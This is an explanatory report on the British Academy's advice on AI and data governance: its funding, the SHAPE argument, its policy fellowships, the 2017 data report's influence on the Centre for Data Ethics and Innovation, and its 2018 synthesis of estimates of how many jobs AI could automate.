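# The British Academy's reports and evidence on AI, governance and society

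## What is the British Academy, and why does it advise on AI?

The British Academy is the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Scholars proposed it in 1899 to represent Britain at meetings of European and American academies, and it received its royal charter in 1902. Its counterpart in the natural sciences is the much older Royal Society. The two academies worked together on a 2017 report on data governance and a 2018 review of AI and work.

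The Academy is legally a charity and a private, self-governing corporation. Its charter gives its object as "the promotion of the study of the humanities and social sciences", and the British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2026) describes three roles that follow from it. First, the Academy is a fellowship of over 1,800 scholars who hold the title of Fellow (FBA), in subjects from law, economics and psychology to archaeology and music. Existing Fellows elect new ones each year, and in 2025 they elected 92, including 30 International and 4 Honorary Fellows. Fellows sit on committees and assess grant applications without pay. Second, the Academy funds research. It made awards worth £45.79 million in the year to March 2026, including 456 small research grants and 39 postdoctoral fellowships. Third, its staff and groups of Fellows draw on research to give policy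 advice on subjects ranging from net zero to public service broadcasting.

The British Academy gets most of its money from the state. In 2025-26, grants from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for UK AI policy since 2023, made up £55.74 million of its £68.10 million total income, or about 82 per cent. The year before, DSIT provided £95.23 million out of £106.15 million, about 90 per cent. Two international research funds account for the drop, with one falling from £33.46 million to £2.85 million and the other from £9.24 million to nothing. Government grants made up between 84 and 94 per cent of the Academy's income in every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. The trustees list public funding first among their principal risks, and the president, Susan Smith, wants a "more financially independent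 Academy".

So a department that the Academy advises on AI also pays for most of what the Academy does. The Academy gives its advice in several ways. Working groups of Fellows oversee reports, and these groups sometimes include someone from the body that commissioned the work. For example, the British Academy's *Digital Society* page lists Carrie Heitmeyer of the Government Office for Science as a member of the group that led a 2022 project on technology and inequality, which her office had commissioned. The Academy also sends written evidence to select committees and answers government consultations, such as the one on copyright and AI that closed in early 2025. It holds private roundtables too. One, in February 2022, brought scholars together with the Office for AI, the government unit then drafting a white paper on regulation. Another, in October 2023, was one of four official events before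 the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and in the summit chair's statement the UK Government named the Academy among the hosts of preparatory discussions. The published notes of these two meetings give the main points without naming the speakers, so a reader cannot tell how many participants shared a given view.

This work has been part of a programme called Digital Society since 2022. In late 2023 the Academy gave the programme a four-stage plan based on the question of what makes a good digital society. The stages are, in order, possibilities, principles, processes for applying them, and practice. By March 2026 the Academy had identified a set of principles for digital policymaking, including AI governance, and had sent a "Digital and AI explainer" to selected policymakers.

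### The argument for SHAPE

The Academy calls its disciplines SHAPE, for Social Sciences, Humanities and the Arts for People and the Economy. The name is a counterpart to STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and it carries a claim about usefulness. Applied to AI, the claim comes to an argument with three premises:

1. What an AI system does to people depends on the institutions, laws, workplaces and culture around it, as well as on how well its engineers built it.
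2. The SHAPE disciplines study those surroundings.
3. Choices made early, when a system or a rule is still on paper, limit what anyone can put right later.

If all three hold, SHAPE researchers should help design and regulate AI from the start, rather than being called in afterwards to study the damage.

The British Academy (2022) states the first premise most fully in its summary of a roundtable with the Office for AI. The Academy wrote that the problems discussed were ones that "technical expertise cannot address on its own", because they arose from the social environment in which people use the tools. Its example was the statistical model that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to help set pupils' grades in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school exams. According to the summary, the model met its specification and made good decisions on the data it had, but its makers failed to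 allow for the context and for how people would react, and the public backlash was enormous. This is a charitable view of the model, since many critics thought the grades themselves unfair, which would make the failure partly technical. The example still shows that a tool can satisfy its designers and fail in use.

The lawyers at the roundtable gave a better example of the second premise. Judicial review, in which courts check whether a public body acted lawfully, assumes that a person or an institution made the decision. If an AI system generates the decision, a citizen who would normally be entitled to a hearing may find nobody answerable for it. Participants concluded that a regulatory strategy that ignores the opacity of AI could itself be challenged in court. Engineering skill alone would not reveal this problem. The British Academy (2023) used history to make a similar point in the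 note it issued after its roundtable with DSIT, citing the roads, rules and habits that had to develop around the motor car, and the backlash after officials and companies handled public engagement on genetically modified organisms badly. In the same note, it called for quantitative and qualitative social research to catch unexpected effects of AI as they emerge, with the time and funding to collect the data.

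The third premise has the least support. The 2022 summary recommends that regulation cover the whole "socio-technical" lifecycle of an AI system, from conception to deployment, because what happens at one stage can affect the others. This is plausible, and it fits the broader view in the Academy's overview of its policy themes that digital technologies "shape and are shaped by our society". But the summary asserts it without comparing projects that brought in social scientists early with projects that did not. Other bodies in the sector make the case in similar terms. *The critical role of SHAPE disciplines in the advancement of AI*, from London Higher, which represents universities in the capital, describes the disciplines as "active participants in directing or regulating change".

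On 11 February 2025 the Academy held a panel at the AI Fringe, a series of events meant to broaden the discussion around the AI Action Summit in Paris. The subject was the part that the SHAPE disciplines can play in "aligning AI with the public interest". Sonia Livingstone FBA, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, chaired it. The Academy lists four panellists: Kate Miltner, a lecturer in data, AI and society at Sheffield; Shalom Lappin FBA, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London; Sarah Gold, who runs the company Projects by IF; and John Taylor, chief executive of action.ai. They were asked to consider the "unique value" of SHAPE and how its disciplines could help determine what AI in the public interest looks like. That wording presupposes that SHAPE has a unique value. Lappin is a Fellow of the Academy even though natural language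 processing is a technical branch of AI, so the border between SHAPE and STEM is less sharp than the two acronyms suggest.

### How well the argument holds

One reason for caution is that the Academy represents the disciplines it recommends, so it would be likely to find them essential to AI policy whether or not they were. The British Academy's *response to the UK Government consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by explaining that government and charities fund it "to promote the SHAPE disciplines and the institutions that support them".

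The argument could still be right. Computer scientists and AI companies also tend to recommend more of what they supply, and a minister who refused to hear interested parties would hear from hardly anyone. But the British Academy's interest is a reason to ask for more proof, and the supporting evidence has some of the same weakness. The British Academy and the Academy of Social Sciences commissioned the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science to assess the value and impact of SHAPE research. In the Academy of Social Sciences' *New report reveals real-world impact of social sciences and humanities research*, Simon Swain, a vice-president of the British Academy, called that impact "extensive and profound". A collection of successes can show that such research sometimes matters, but it is a poor guide to how often it does or whether it matters for AI.

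The other difficulty is that including SHAPE expertise does not settle which policy to choose, because lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree with each other, and often among themselves. The SHAPE expertise at the 2022 roundtable supported conflicting approaches. Participants widely agreed that regulating AI purely sector by sector would miss disadvantages that build up across sectors, and some wanted a human role in AI decisions to be mandatory. There was also a warning that rules stricter than those of other countries could leave the UK at an economic disadvantage.

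The best reply is that advice on whom to consult can identify constraints that any policy has to meet, even though it was never meant to settle the policy. The point about judicial review is one example, since a government keen to automate its decisions needs to know about it as much as a wary one does. This reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. Whitehall already employs many economists and lawyers, so the recommendation matters most for disciplines that officials seldom hear from, such as history or anthropology, and for the stage at which officials hear from them.

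An example of an AI decision that SHAPE research changed would strengthen the argument more than restating it. The Ofqual affair is not such an example, because it involved a lack of advice. In its latest annual report, the British Academy does claim influence on energy policy, saying that insights from its Net Zero Governance programme were "embedded" in the government's public participation plan for clean energy. That is the Academy's own account, and it does not show what the plan would have lacked without those insights. For Digital Society, the same report lists principles, an advisory group, the explainer and a series of "policy labs" with officials and industry, but gives no example of an AI decision that any of them changed.

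### Placing researchers inside government

The Innovation Fellowships come closest to putting the argument into practice. Innovation Fellows are grant-holders, not elected Fellows of the Academy. Under the scheme's policy-led route, they spend 12 months working with a government department or regulator. The British Academy's guidance for applicants, *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2024-25, Route B*, argues that policymakers need good evidence at the right moment, and that researchers outside these organisations struggle to influence policy because influence depends on timing and negotiation.

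The Academy runs the Digital Society fellowships with Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on responsible AI. The University of Edinburgh leads BRAID in partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC, and describes it as a six-year programme worth £15.9 million. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body, funds BRAID and shares the cost of the fellowships with DSIT.

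The 2024-25 call offered five hosts: the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS); DSIT's AI Policy Directorate; DSIT's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI systems; the communications regulator Ofcom; and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four regulators coordinate their work. The plan was for up to six awards, but the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025) announcement lists seven, worth about £640,000 in total.

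| Innovation Fellow | University | Host | Topic | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Frost | Creative Arts | DCMS | Digital innovation and growth across the UK | £64,102 |
| Richard Osborne | Glasgow | DCMS | AI, intellectual property and the creative industries | £88,821 |
| Natalie Leesakul | Nottingham | AI Policy Directorate | Effect of AI regulation on business and consumer adoption | £106,704 |
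| Jack Stilgoe | University College London | AI Safety Institute | Government's approach to AI safety | £93,866 |
| Stergios Aidinlis | Durham | DRCF | AI regulation and auditing | £72,495 |
| Yiquan Gu | Reading | DRCF | AI regulation and auditing | £119,718 |
| Pieter Verdegem | Westminster | Ofcom | AI and public trust in information | £94,286 |

Several of these topics are specific, unlike "include SHAPE". The question in Leesakul's brief is how far different kinds of regulation lead people and firms to adopt AI, perhaps by building trust. Any answer would be relevant to whether the UK should legislate. Verdegem's brief includes the question of how AI-generated information affects trust in news among groups who may be especially susceptible.

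However, the hosts helped to write the briefs, and a host's priorities can change. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also strengthened the institute's focus on security risks, as techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes. The call had invited a researcher to study the effects of advanced AI on "people and society", a wider remit than the one the institute now stresses.

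Published results are hard to find. The Academy's announcement gives topics and funding amounts. Notices from the Fellows' institutions, such as Horizon CDT's *Congratulations to Natalie Leesakul* (2025) and the University of Westminster's *Dr Pieter Verdegem awarded Innovation Fellowship from British Academy* (2025), announce the awards and describe the planned work. Stilgoe, Verdegem, Aidinlis and Gu appear to have published no findings from their placements by December 2026. Some of the work may have gone to officials in private, which is partly the purpose of a placement, but in that case outsiders cannot judge it. The Academy has completed a baseline study of the Innovation Fellowships, which should make later effects easier to measure.

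The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2026-27, Route B Policy-led Scope Summary* (2026) lists two placements for the next round. At the DRCF, suggested topics include the risks of depending on AI suppliers and systems, cybersecurity threats from frontier AI models and quantum computing, and what consumers understand about their data rights. The DRCF has no statutory powers and gives its member regulators no formal advice, so a Fellow there would have to persuade each regulator separately. The other placement is with the Department for Work and Pensions and Skills England, the government's skills body, which wants to know where AI training should be directed, and to whom, so that labour market inequalities do not widen. Applicants need not submit a research proposal, and Skills England is open to the Fellow helping to shape the work. But the government has already fixed its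 aim of training 10 million workers in AI, and the Fellow's research will inform how to carry it out.

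## What did the Academy and the Royal Society propose for governing data, and what followed?

In June 2017 the British Academy and the Royal Society published *Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017), a report on how Britain should govern data. Ottoline Leyser, a plant biologist who chaired the Royal Society's science policy advisory group, led the work with Genevra Richardson, a law professor and the Academy's vice-president for public policy. The report recommended high-level principles and a new body to look after the system as a whole. Five months later the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Both academies saw their recommendations reflected in the CDEI, which no longer exists as a separate body.

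### Why the existing rules fell short

Data governance covers the laws, institutions, standards and habits that determine how people collect, share and use data. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), issued for the launch, acknowledged that existing arrangements supplied much of what Britain needed. However, these arrangements had gaps and operated in silos. Richardson (2017), in *Data management and use*, a blog post with the same title as the report, described a "patchwork" that had grown up sector by sector, with too little thought about what happens when people connect data across sectors. The Academies also produced a landscape review, which summarises the main data regulations, according to the British Academy's *Data governance* page.

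Data protection law applies in every sector, but it covers only personal data, so it no longer applies to a dataset once an organisation has anonymised it. The law is also weak on inferences. *Data management and use*, the British Academy and Royal Society's record of a seminar on 16 October 2017, gives the example of a company that promises not to share a customer's personal data, then uses that data to work out the customer's preferences and sells what it has worked out. In a letter to the chair of the Lords Science and Technology Committee, Leyser (2017) added that the definition of personal data was under strain because new techniques can identify people from ever more kinds of information. Leyser also complained that a grievance about a new technology seemed to have to reach a critical point before anyone clarified the rules.

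Seminar participants heard that some organisations were racing ahead despite this uncertainty, while others were so unsure of what they could do that they did nothing. The report therefore aimed to enable uses of data as much as to restrain them. It identified tensions between capturing the benefits of data and spreading the risks fairly, between improving public services and protecting privacy, and between what is good for individuals and what is good for everyone. The report criticised organisations for often settling these matters without acknowledging them or involving the people affected.

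The project relied more on expert judgement and existing law than on new measurement. Its call for evidence drew 18 submissions, at least seven of them from health and medical research bodies. No individual technology company responded, but the industry's trade association, techUK, did. The deputy chief executive of techUK also sat on the working group.

### Human flourishing and the four principles

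The report's overarching principle is that systems of data governance should promote human flourishing. Davis (2018), in *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, explained the phrase on behalf of the Academy, where Lisa Davis was head of policy. It takes in wellbeing and the need for individuals and communities to thrive, and it is "deliberately broad". In a dispute, it is meant to remind people that data should serve society and that society does not serve data. Four principles sit beneath it. Systems of data governance should:

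- protect the rights and interests of individuals and of groups;
- settle trade-offs over data in the open, with somebody answerable for them and a say for those affected;
- look for what works elsewhere, and learn from failures as well as successes;
- strengthen the democratic institutions that already exist.

A case the Academies discussed at the October 2017 seminar shows how far the principles apply. A city can learn how passengers travel by recording when their phones connect to wifi. The only comment in the seminar record is that this raises "issues of adequate consent", but each principle can be applied to the case in turn.

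Passengers have an individual interest in privacy, because a record of one phone's movements can reveal where its owner lives and works. Passengers, including those who would rather not be tracked, also have a collective interest in less crowded trains. The principle on rights and interests requires the transport authority to consider both. Keeping identifiable records indefinitely for no stated purpose would be hard to justify under this principle, but it provides no way to decide how much privacy to give up for less crowding.

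The principle on trade-offs rules out collecting the data in secret. The authority would have to tell passengers what it was doing, name somebody answerable for it, and hear from those affected, including people without smartphones, whose journeys the data would miss. The seminar's discussion of health data suggests that a poster at the station would not be enough, since participants saw no value in transparency if the public cannot understand what it is shown. The principle of learning from success and failure suggests running a trial, publishing the results, and studying earlier mistakes such as care.data, the abandoned scheme to gather patients' records from English GPs. The democratic principle suggests that elected politicians should answer for the scheme, but it gives no guidance on what they should do if most passengers approve and a minority strongly objects.

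The principles settle more about procedure than about the outcome. They leave open whether passengers must agree to the tracking or merely know about it, and whether the authority may sell the results to advertisers. A critic could fairly say that almost any organisation would claim to promote human flourishing. The Academies answered that good governance depends on context, since the risks in online shopping differ from those in healthcare. That is reasonable, but it means the principles offer little guidance until somebody applies them to a particular case.

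A year later the Academies returned to the idea that people own "their" data. The British Academy, Royal Society and techUK's *Data ownership, rights and controls* records a seminar on 3 October 2018 whose discussion went firmly against the idea, although ownership might seem to settle the wifi case in the passenger's favour. Copying data, unlike stealing a bag, usually leaves the original where it was. Data are also often about several people at once, as genetic data are about a whole family. Neither common nor civil law offers a basis for owning data.

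Participants thought consent was not much better, because people who had to approve every use of data about them would have time for nothing else. They favoured a bundle of rights, such as a right to have data about oneself used only in fair and reasonable ways, together with institutions that people could trust to look after data for them. On this view, the passenger does not own the wifi record but can still insist that the authority use it fairly. The seminar did not settle who would hold the corresponding duty. Its record summarises the discussion and is not the organisers' policy, though the campaign group Connected by Data has since cited it in *We can change how we talk about data* to argue against the language of ownership.

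### The stewardship body

The report wanted an independent "stewardship body" to make sure that somebody was applying the principles everywhere. It would not replace the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, or any other regulator. Its job would be to check that across the whole system people were performing three functions, which the British Academy and Royal Society later called their ABC:

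- **Anticipate, monitor and evaluate:** consider alternative futures, manage risks, keep pace with change and reflect on performance.
- **Build practices and set standards:** develop sound practices that can spread quickly between sectors.
- **Clarify, enforce and remedy:** make sure there are adequate arrangements for gathering evidence, debating it and deciding, and for acting through permissions, incentives, penalties and remedies for harm.

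Insurance is one area where a sector regulator might miss a problem that such a body would catch. In a paper for the 2017 seminar, Guy Cohen of the privacy company Privitar pointed out that insurance lets people share risks that none of them could bear alone. As insurers learn to predict each person's risk more exactly, some people may become uninsurable, and this could happen even if every insurer priced accurately and within the law. Cohen wanted the new body to spot the loss of social functions like this one early and plan for it with industry and government.

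The report left the body's legal form to political and public debate and listed the qualities it should have. It should be independent of industry, civil society, academia and government; deeply connected to diverse communities; expert across disciplines; closely tied to decision processes; durable and visible; and nationally focused but globally relevant. Independence is hard to combine with closeness to decisions, because the surest way for a body to influence a minister's decisions is to work for the minister. Openness was meant to let the body work close to decision-makers without any one group capturing it.

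The precedent came from fertility treatment. *Data Governance*, an early British Academy page about the project, recounts how the Warnock inquiry examined the ethics of the new fertility science in the 1980s and recommended a Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the page credits with "independent, authoritative and trusted advice". The HFEA is also a statutory regulator that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, so clinics cannot ignore it. Data use would be harder to license, because almost every organisation in the country uses data, whereas fertility treatment involves a few procedures in known clinics. The Academies themselves acknowledged that data might be the more complicated case. The features that could carry over were the HFEA's permanence and its distance from ministers.

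### From the proposal to the Centre

In January 2017 the government responded to a Commons committee report on robotics and AI. In a comment posted by the British Academy (2017), the co-chairs welcomed the signal that ministers would draw on expertise and hoped that the project would inform the best framework. They did not call for a new body, but the project already aimed to propose a "sustained and flexible platform" for debating data governance, according to notes of a July 2016 seminar (British Academy and Royal Society, 2016). The Academies therefore expected from the start to recommend some kind of lasting institution, which makes their finding that one was needed less surprising.

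The Chancellor announced the CDEI in the Budget of 22 November 2017. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) set out the plan the following June, and the department's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) gave the final terms in November.

| | Stewardship body in the 2017 report | CDEI in November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
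| Independence | Independent of government, industry, academia and civil society | Advisory committee of the department, staffed by its civil servants; chair agrees the yearly work programme with the minister |
| Powers | Recommend action to others, or act itself as needed | Advice only; government to answer substantive recommendations within six months |
| Statutory footing | Legal form left open, but the body should be durable | None yet; promised after an initial phase |
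| Remit | Oversee all the functions of data governance, public and private | Find gaps in the governance of data and AI, identify best practice, advise government |

The Academies welcomed the June plan in their joint response. They supported giving the Centre a statutory footing but no regulatory powers, reasoning that other bodies might hesitate to engage with a regulator. They suggested that Parliament might one day require regulators to consult the Centre and take account of its findings, much as the Digital Economy Act 2017 requires some bodies to consult the Office for National Statistics before changing how they collect data. They also wanted public dialogue to be more prominent. The final terms put no duty on regulators. They did give engagement with citizens its own line, though many of the more than 100 respondents had asked for something similar.

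The Academies said surprisingly little about independence. Under the June plan, the chair was already accountable to the Secretary of State, and the Centre's work was expected to take account of the government's priorities. The response repeated that a stewardship body should be independent of government but did not object to this arrangement. It also said that the Centre's three functions mirrored the report's own. The first two do, in similar wording, but the third changed from "clarify, enforce and remedy" to "advise on the need for action", which is much weaker even for a body that was only meant to oversee enforcement by others.

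The government took up a version of the report's second recommendation but not its first, the principles. Davis had hoped in January 2018 that the Centre would adopt and promote the Academies' principles. The draft terms of reference in June included "setting high-level ethical principles for the deployment of data and AI", but the final version did not. Neither version made human flourishing the Centre's purpose.

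The comparison with the fertility regulator came up again when ministers presented the final plan to Parliament. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, speaking for the Labour opposition, recalled that he and his colleagues had wanted a body modelled on the independent HFEA, and asked how much of that thinking remained. Very little of it remained, and the department's June and November plans did not include the comparison. In the Commons, the minister Margot James promised that the Centre would become "totally independent of the Government in due course", with a law to follow when parliamentary time allowed (Streetguide, *Parliamentary Debate*).

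### How far did the report cause the Centre?

The Academies quickly linked the new body to their report. Leyser wrote a week after the Budget that it "reflects our recommendations", and Davis called it "in part a direct response" to one of them. The best-known acknowledgement is *Using data for the public good* (2020), a guest post on the Royal Society's site by Roger Taylor, then the CDEI's chair. Taylor (2020) wrote that the 2017 report "helped set the wheels in motion within the government". His account carries some weight because he chaired the Centre. But he was writing to welcome another Royal Society publication, and the government named him as chair a year after it had decided to create the Centre.

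The idea also predated the report. In February 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a council of data ethics, and the Royal Statistical Society called for a new body the same month. UKAuthority's *Government plans Council of Data Science Ethics* reported that the government agreed, and a techUK statement on Wired-Gov placed the council inside the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The 2017 Conservative manifesto then included a commitment on data ethics. The election was on 8 June, three weeks before the Academies launched their report, so the report cannot have prompted that commitment, although ministers may have known of the project while it was under way.

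According to the government's June 2018 consultation, the Centre "evolves from a manifesto commitment on data ethics" and from wider calls for a new body. A footnote cites the Academies' report first among those calls, followed by the Commons committee and the Royal Statistical Society. It refers to 24 pages of the Academies' report and one page from each of the other two. The footnote does not include the Hall-Pesenti review of the AI industry, published in October 2017, but the consultation credits that review with the idea of data trusts, a framework for sharing data, which became part of the Centre's early work. In an annex, the government thanks the sources of 14 reports and initiatives.

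Stevenson offered another origin, in amendments that opposition peers had proposed to the Data Protection Bill. He said these built on "excellent work by the Royal Society and others", so the report could still have reached ministers partly through peers who had read it.

Some data ethics body would probably have appeared without the report, since the governing party had already made a commitment on the subject. The report's influence is easier to see in the body's design. The body surveys the whole landscape, leaves regulation to existing regulators and has functions very close to the Academies' ABC, which suggests that officials drew on the report. This is not proof, because the same organisations were talking to one another throughout. The Royal Statistical Society, for example, made its own proposal and also gave evidence to the Academies.

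### What became of the Centre

At the start, Davis worried mainly that the £9 million Centre would become a talking shop that issued one-off reports on abstract issues. But it took on practical subjects, including algorithmic bias and online targeting. In 2020 its *AI Barometer*, which drew on more than 120 experts, found that unclear regulation and governance was among the largest barriers to using data and AI well. The Academies had made a similar diagnosis three years earlier.

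Parliament never passed the law that would have made the Centre independent. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and the official notice described it as a directorate with the role of developing tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI. In January 2025 the Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that its work would move into the Government Digital Service and the AI Opportunities Unit, both inside DSIT. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) records that the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that October that the change of name had not altered the remit, though the functions had evolved. In another answer, he assigned the work on algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies to the Government Digital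 Service (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Even if the Centre's tasks continue, teams spread across one department cannot easily stand outside the system and see all of it, as a stewardship body was supposed to do. Because the Centre had no statutory basis, ministers could rename it and then divide it up without a vote in Parliament. The HFEA's founders had protected it from this by setting it up in statute.

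### The Ada Lovelace Institute

A second institution from the same period, the Ada Lovelace Institute, has lasted. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in early 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. The British Academy played a limited part. The foundation described a partnership of organisations that it had convened over six months, and Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics* lists the Academy among eight "contributing partners" that the foundation had consulted. Nuffield provided the funding of £5 million over five years. The institute's *Our funders* likewise names Nuffield as founder and the Academy as one of several collaborators. Hetan Shah, who became the Academy's chief executive in 2020, was also interim chair of the institute's board at that time, according to the University of Southampton (2020).

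Leyser had expected the CDEI to handle nearer-term questions for government and the Nuffield Foundation's Ada Lovelace Institute to handle longer-term ones. The report had called for a single body that was both independent and close to decisions. The CDEI was close to decisions but belonged to a government department, while the Ada Lovelace Institute is independent but has no formal power over what ministers do.

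The partners have worked together since. The Academy and the institute were among the partners in a workshop on 12 March 2020 on how charities and volunteer groups could find the skills to use open data. The Royal Society's *Data governance* (2020) relates its discussions to the findings of the 2017 report. The CDEI's terms of reference left out human flourishing, but *Flourishing in a Data-Enabled Society*, a joint paper by ALLEA (the federation of European academies) and the Royal Society, made it central to the case for a European approach to data governance.

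## What did the Academy find about AI, jobs and digital inequality?

In September 2018, the British Academy and the Royal Society published a joint study of AI and jobs. They concluded that AI would change work substantially but not end it, that 10 to 30 per cent of British jobs were highly automatable, and that people with low pay and few qualifications would probably suffer most. So far, the conclusion about who would suffer most has proved less accurate than the one about work overall. The Academy later worked with University College London (UCL) on the quality of jobs and with Skills England on training, and in 2022 it studied technology and inequality for the government.

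The Royal Society and British Academy's *The impact of artificial intelligence on work* is an evidence synthesis, which gathers and weighs existing studies. Four people steered it: Nick Crafts, an economic historian at Warwick; Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge machine learning researcher and chief scientist at Uber; Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist at Oxford; and Alan Wilson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute. Richardson (2018), in *Gauging the impact of artificial intelligence on work*, explained that the Academy wanted to look past the hype and find out how much certainty the evidence allowed.

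The academies commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to review the literature, and it published its own account as *The impact of artificial intelligence on work* (2018). The consultants collected more than 160 documents and read about 50 of them in detail. They also interviewed four experts, including Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England. The British Academy's launch announcement, *'The future of work is in our hands'* (2018), mentioned evidence from "over 160 papers", which makes the evidence base sound broader than it was. Only eight of the shortlisted publications estimated how many jobs AI might displace.

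### Why the estimates ran from 9 to 47 per cent

The best-known high estimate came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who in 2013 put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation. The best-known low estimate came from a 2016 paper by Melanie Arntz and two colleagues for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found 9 per cent of jobs at high risk in the United States and 10 per cent in the UK. The two teams reached these different figures from the same view of what machines could do.

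That opinion came from a workshop in Oxford. Frey and Osborne asked machine learning researchers whether state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do the tasks of 70 occupations. The researchers said yes for 37 of them. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on these answers, together with data on the skills each occupation needs, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their list. They counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was 70 per cent or more.

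Frontier Economics attributed the gap mainly to how the two studies treated workers in the same occupation. Frey and Osborne assumed they all did the same job, so every registered nurse had the same risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues used data on individual workers' tasks, so two nurses could have different risks.

In a made-up example, a town has 100 jobs, held by 50 accounts clerks and 50 carers. Ten of the clerks enter data all day. The other 40 also settle disputes with customers and train new staff.

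| Illustrative group | Risk if every clerk counts as the same | Risk if each worker's tasks count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clerks who only enter data | 72% | 92% |
| 40 clerks with mixed tasks | 72% | 67% |
| 50 carers | 20% | 20% |
| **Share of the town's jobs at high risk** | **50%** | **10%** |

The average risk for a clerk is 72 per cent in both columns, but the headline share at high risk drops from 50 to 10 per cent because 40 clerks fall just below the cut-off. Something similar happened with real data when two OECD researchers, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, swapped one source of information about British jobs for another. The share at high risk dropped from 12 to 3 per cent, although the average risk did not change.

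Estimates based on tasks are not always low. The accountancy firm PwC used this approach and estimated that 30 per cent of UK jobs were at high risk of automation by the mid-2030s. Its results depended on how many characteristics of workers and jobs it included in its model, and it did not say which ones it had used. The consultancy McKinsey made its own assessment of what machines could do and reported that 43 per cent of British work activities were technically automatable. This share of activities cannot be compared directly with a percentage of jobs.

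The low end of the academies' range of 10 to 30 per cent comes from Arntz and the high end from PwC. The academies called the range an emerging consensus, but both estimates depend on one group of researchers' judgements about 70 occupations. If that group misjudged what machines could do, both estimates are wrong. The academies warned that such studies rest on a few "opinion-gathering exercises" and may be most useful for starting a discussion. That warning is in the body of the synthesis, while the range is in the executive summary and the press release.

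None of these percentages is a forecast of unemployment. An employer may keep a worker because the machine costs more, because the law is unclear or because customers want to deal with a person. AI can also create jobs, and Frontier Economics found no publication that estimated the net effect.

### Pay, places and the pace of change

The academies drew on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to explain why automation need not reduce employment. When a machine takes over a task, the firm needs fewer people to do it. But production becomes cheaper, customers buy more, and the firm needs more people for the tasks that remain. New kinds of task also appear, and investment in more machines lowers costs further. By this account, a slightly productive machine can be worse for workers than a highly productive one, because it replaces them without making the product much cheaper.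 The academies cited some uses of industrial robots in the United States as a case where the gains were too small to make up for the losses.

The academies' main evidence that such adjustments can be slow is the industrial revolution. Wages stagnated for about 80 years while output per worker rose, a period known as Engels' pause. Even famous inventions took decades to affect the economy as a whole. Crafts estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if James Watt had never improved the steam engine. Some groups also suffered losses that don't show up in the averages. For example, many women had earned their own income by spinning yarn by hand, and they came to depend more on men's wages when the work moved into factories. Historians still disagree about living standards in this period, and the academies acknowledged a more optimistic school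 in a footnote.

The academies also used history to argue that technology alone does not determine the outcome. In the 1970s the sociologist Duncan Gallie compared British and French oil refineries that had automated in similar ways. British managers were more accommodating towards unions, and their workers had more say over staffing and conditions. This is good evidence for the academies' view that institutions matter.

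The synthesis described job polarisation in more recent decades. Between 1975 and 1999 Britain gained professional and managerial jobs and low-paid service jobs, and lost clerical and skilled manual ones. Computers had taken over much of the routine work in middle-paid jobs. Displaced workers could rarely move up into jobs that graduates already held, so they competed for manual work that was hard to automate, which held down pay at the bottom.

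The academies expected AI to hit low-paid and less-educated workers harder still. PwC put the risk of automation at 46 per cent for people with GCSEs or less and about 12 per cent for graduates. An American analysis found that 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure, against 4 per cent of those paying over $40, but it ranked jobs using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it is not separate confirmation. The think tank Centre for Cities found that 13 per cent of workers in Oxford and Cambridge were in occupations likely to shrink, compared with 29 per cent in Mansfield, Sunderland and Wakefield. People with less education are also less likely to move for work.

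The evidence on job quality was more limited, and Frontier Economics identified no predictions of AI's overall effect on it. Automation might free people from dull or dangerous tasks, or it might surround them with sensors that record everything they do. Frontier Economics described a shop in Ireland where constant data collection led staff to feel that managers undervalued the time they spent with customers.

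The policy suggestions came from workshop participants and included retraining, help for firms adopting AI, a look at trials of universal basic income, and a broader curriculum after the age of 16. The academies called the case for a broader curriculum "strong", but the synthesis includes no study comparing how people with broad and narrow schooling cope with automation. The proposal is a reasonable guess about the future, and it also favours the subjects that the two academies represent.

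### How the findings have aged

The assumptions about AI's abilities have proved the least accurate. The academies reported a broad consensus that AI was best suited to routine tasks, and most of the studies they used ranked graduate work among the safest. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write essays and computer code. In April 2023, the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's report *Post-pandemic economic growth* noted that law firms were already interested in using ChatGPT to analyse contracts. Laurence Turner of the GMB union told the committee that AI was spreading in work once classed as highly skilled, such as finance and medicine.

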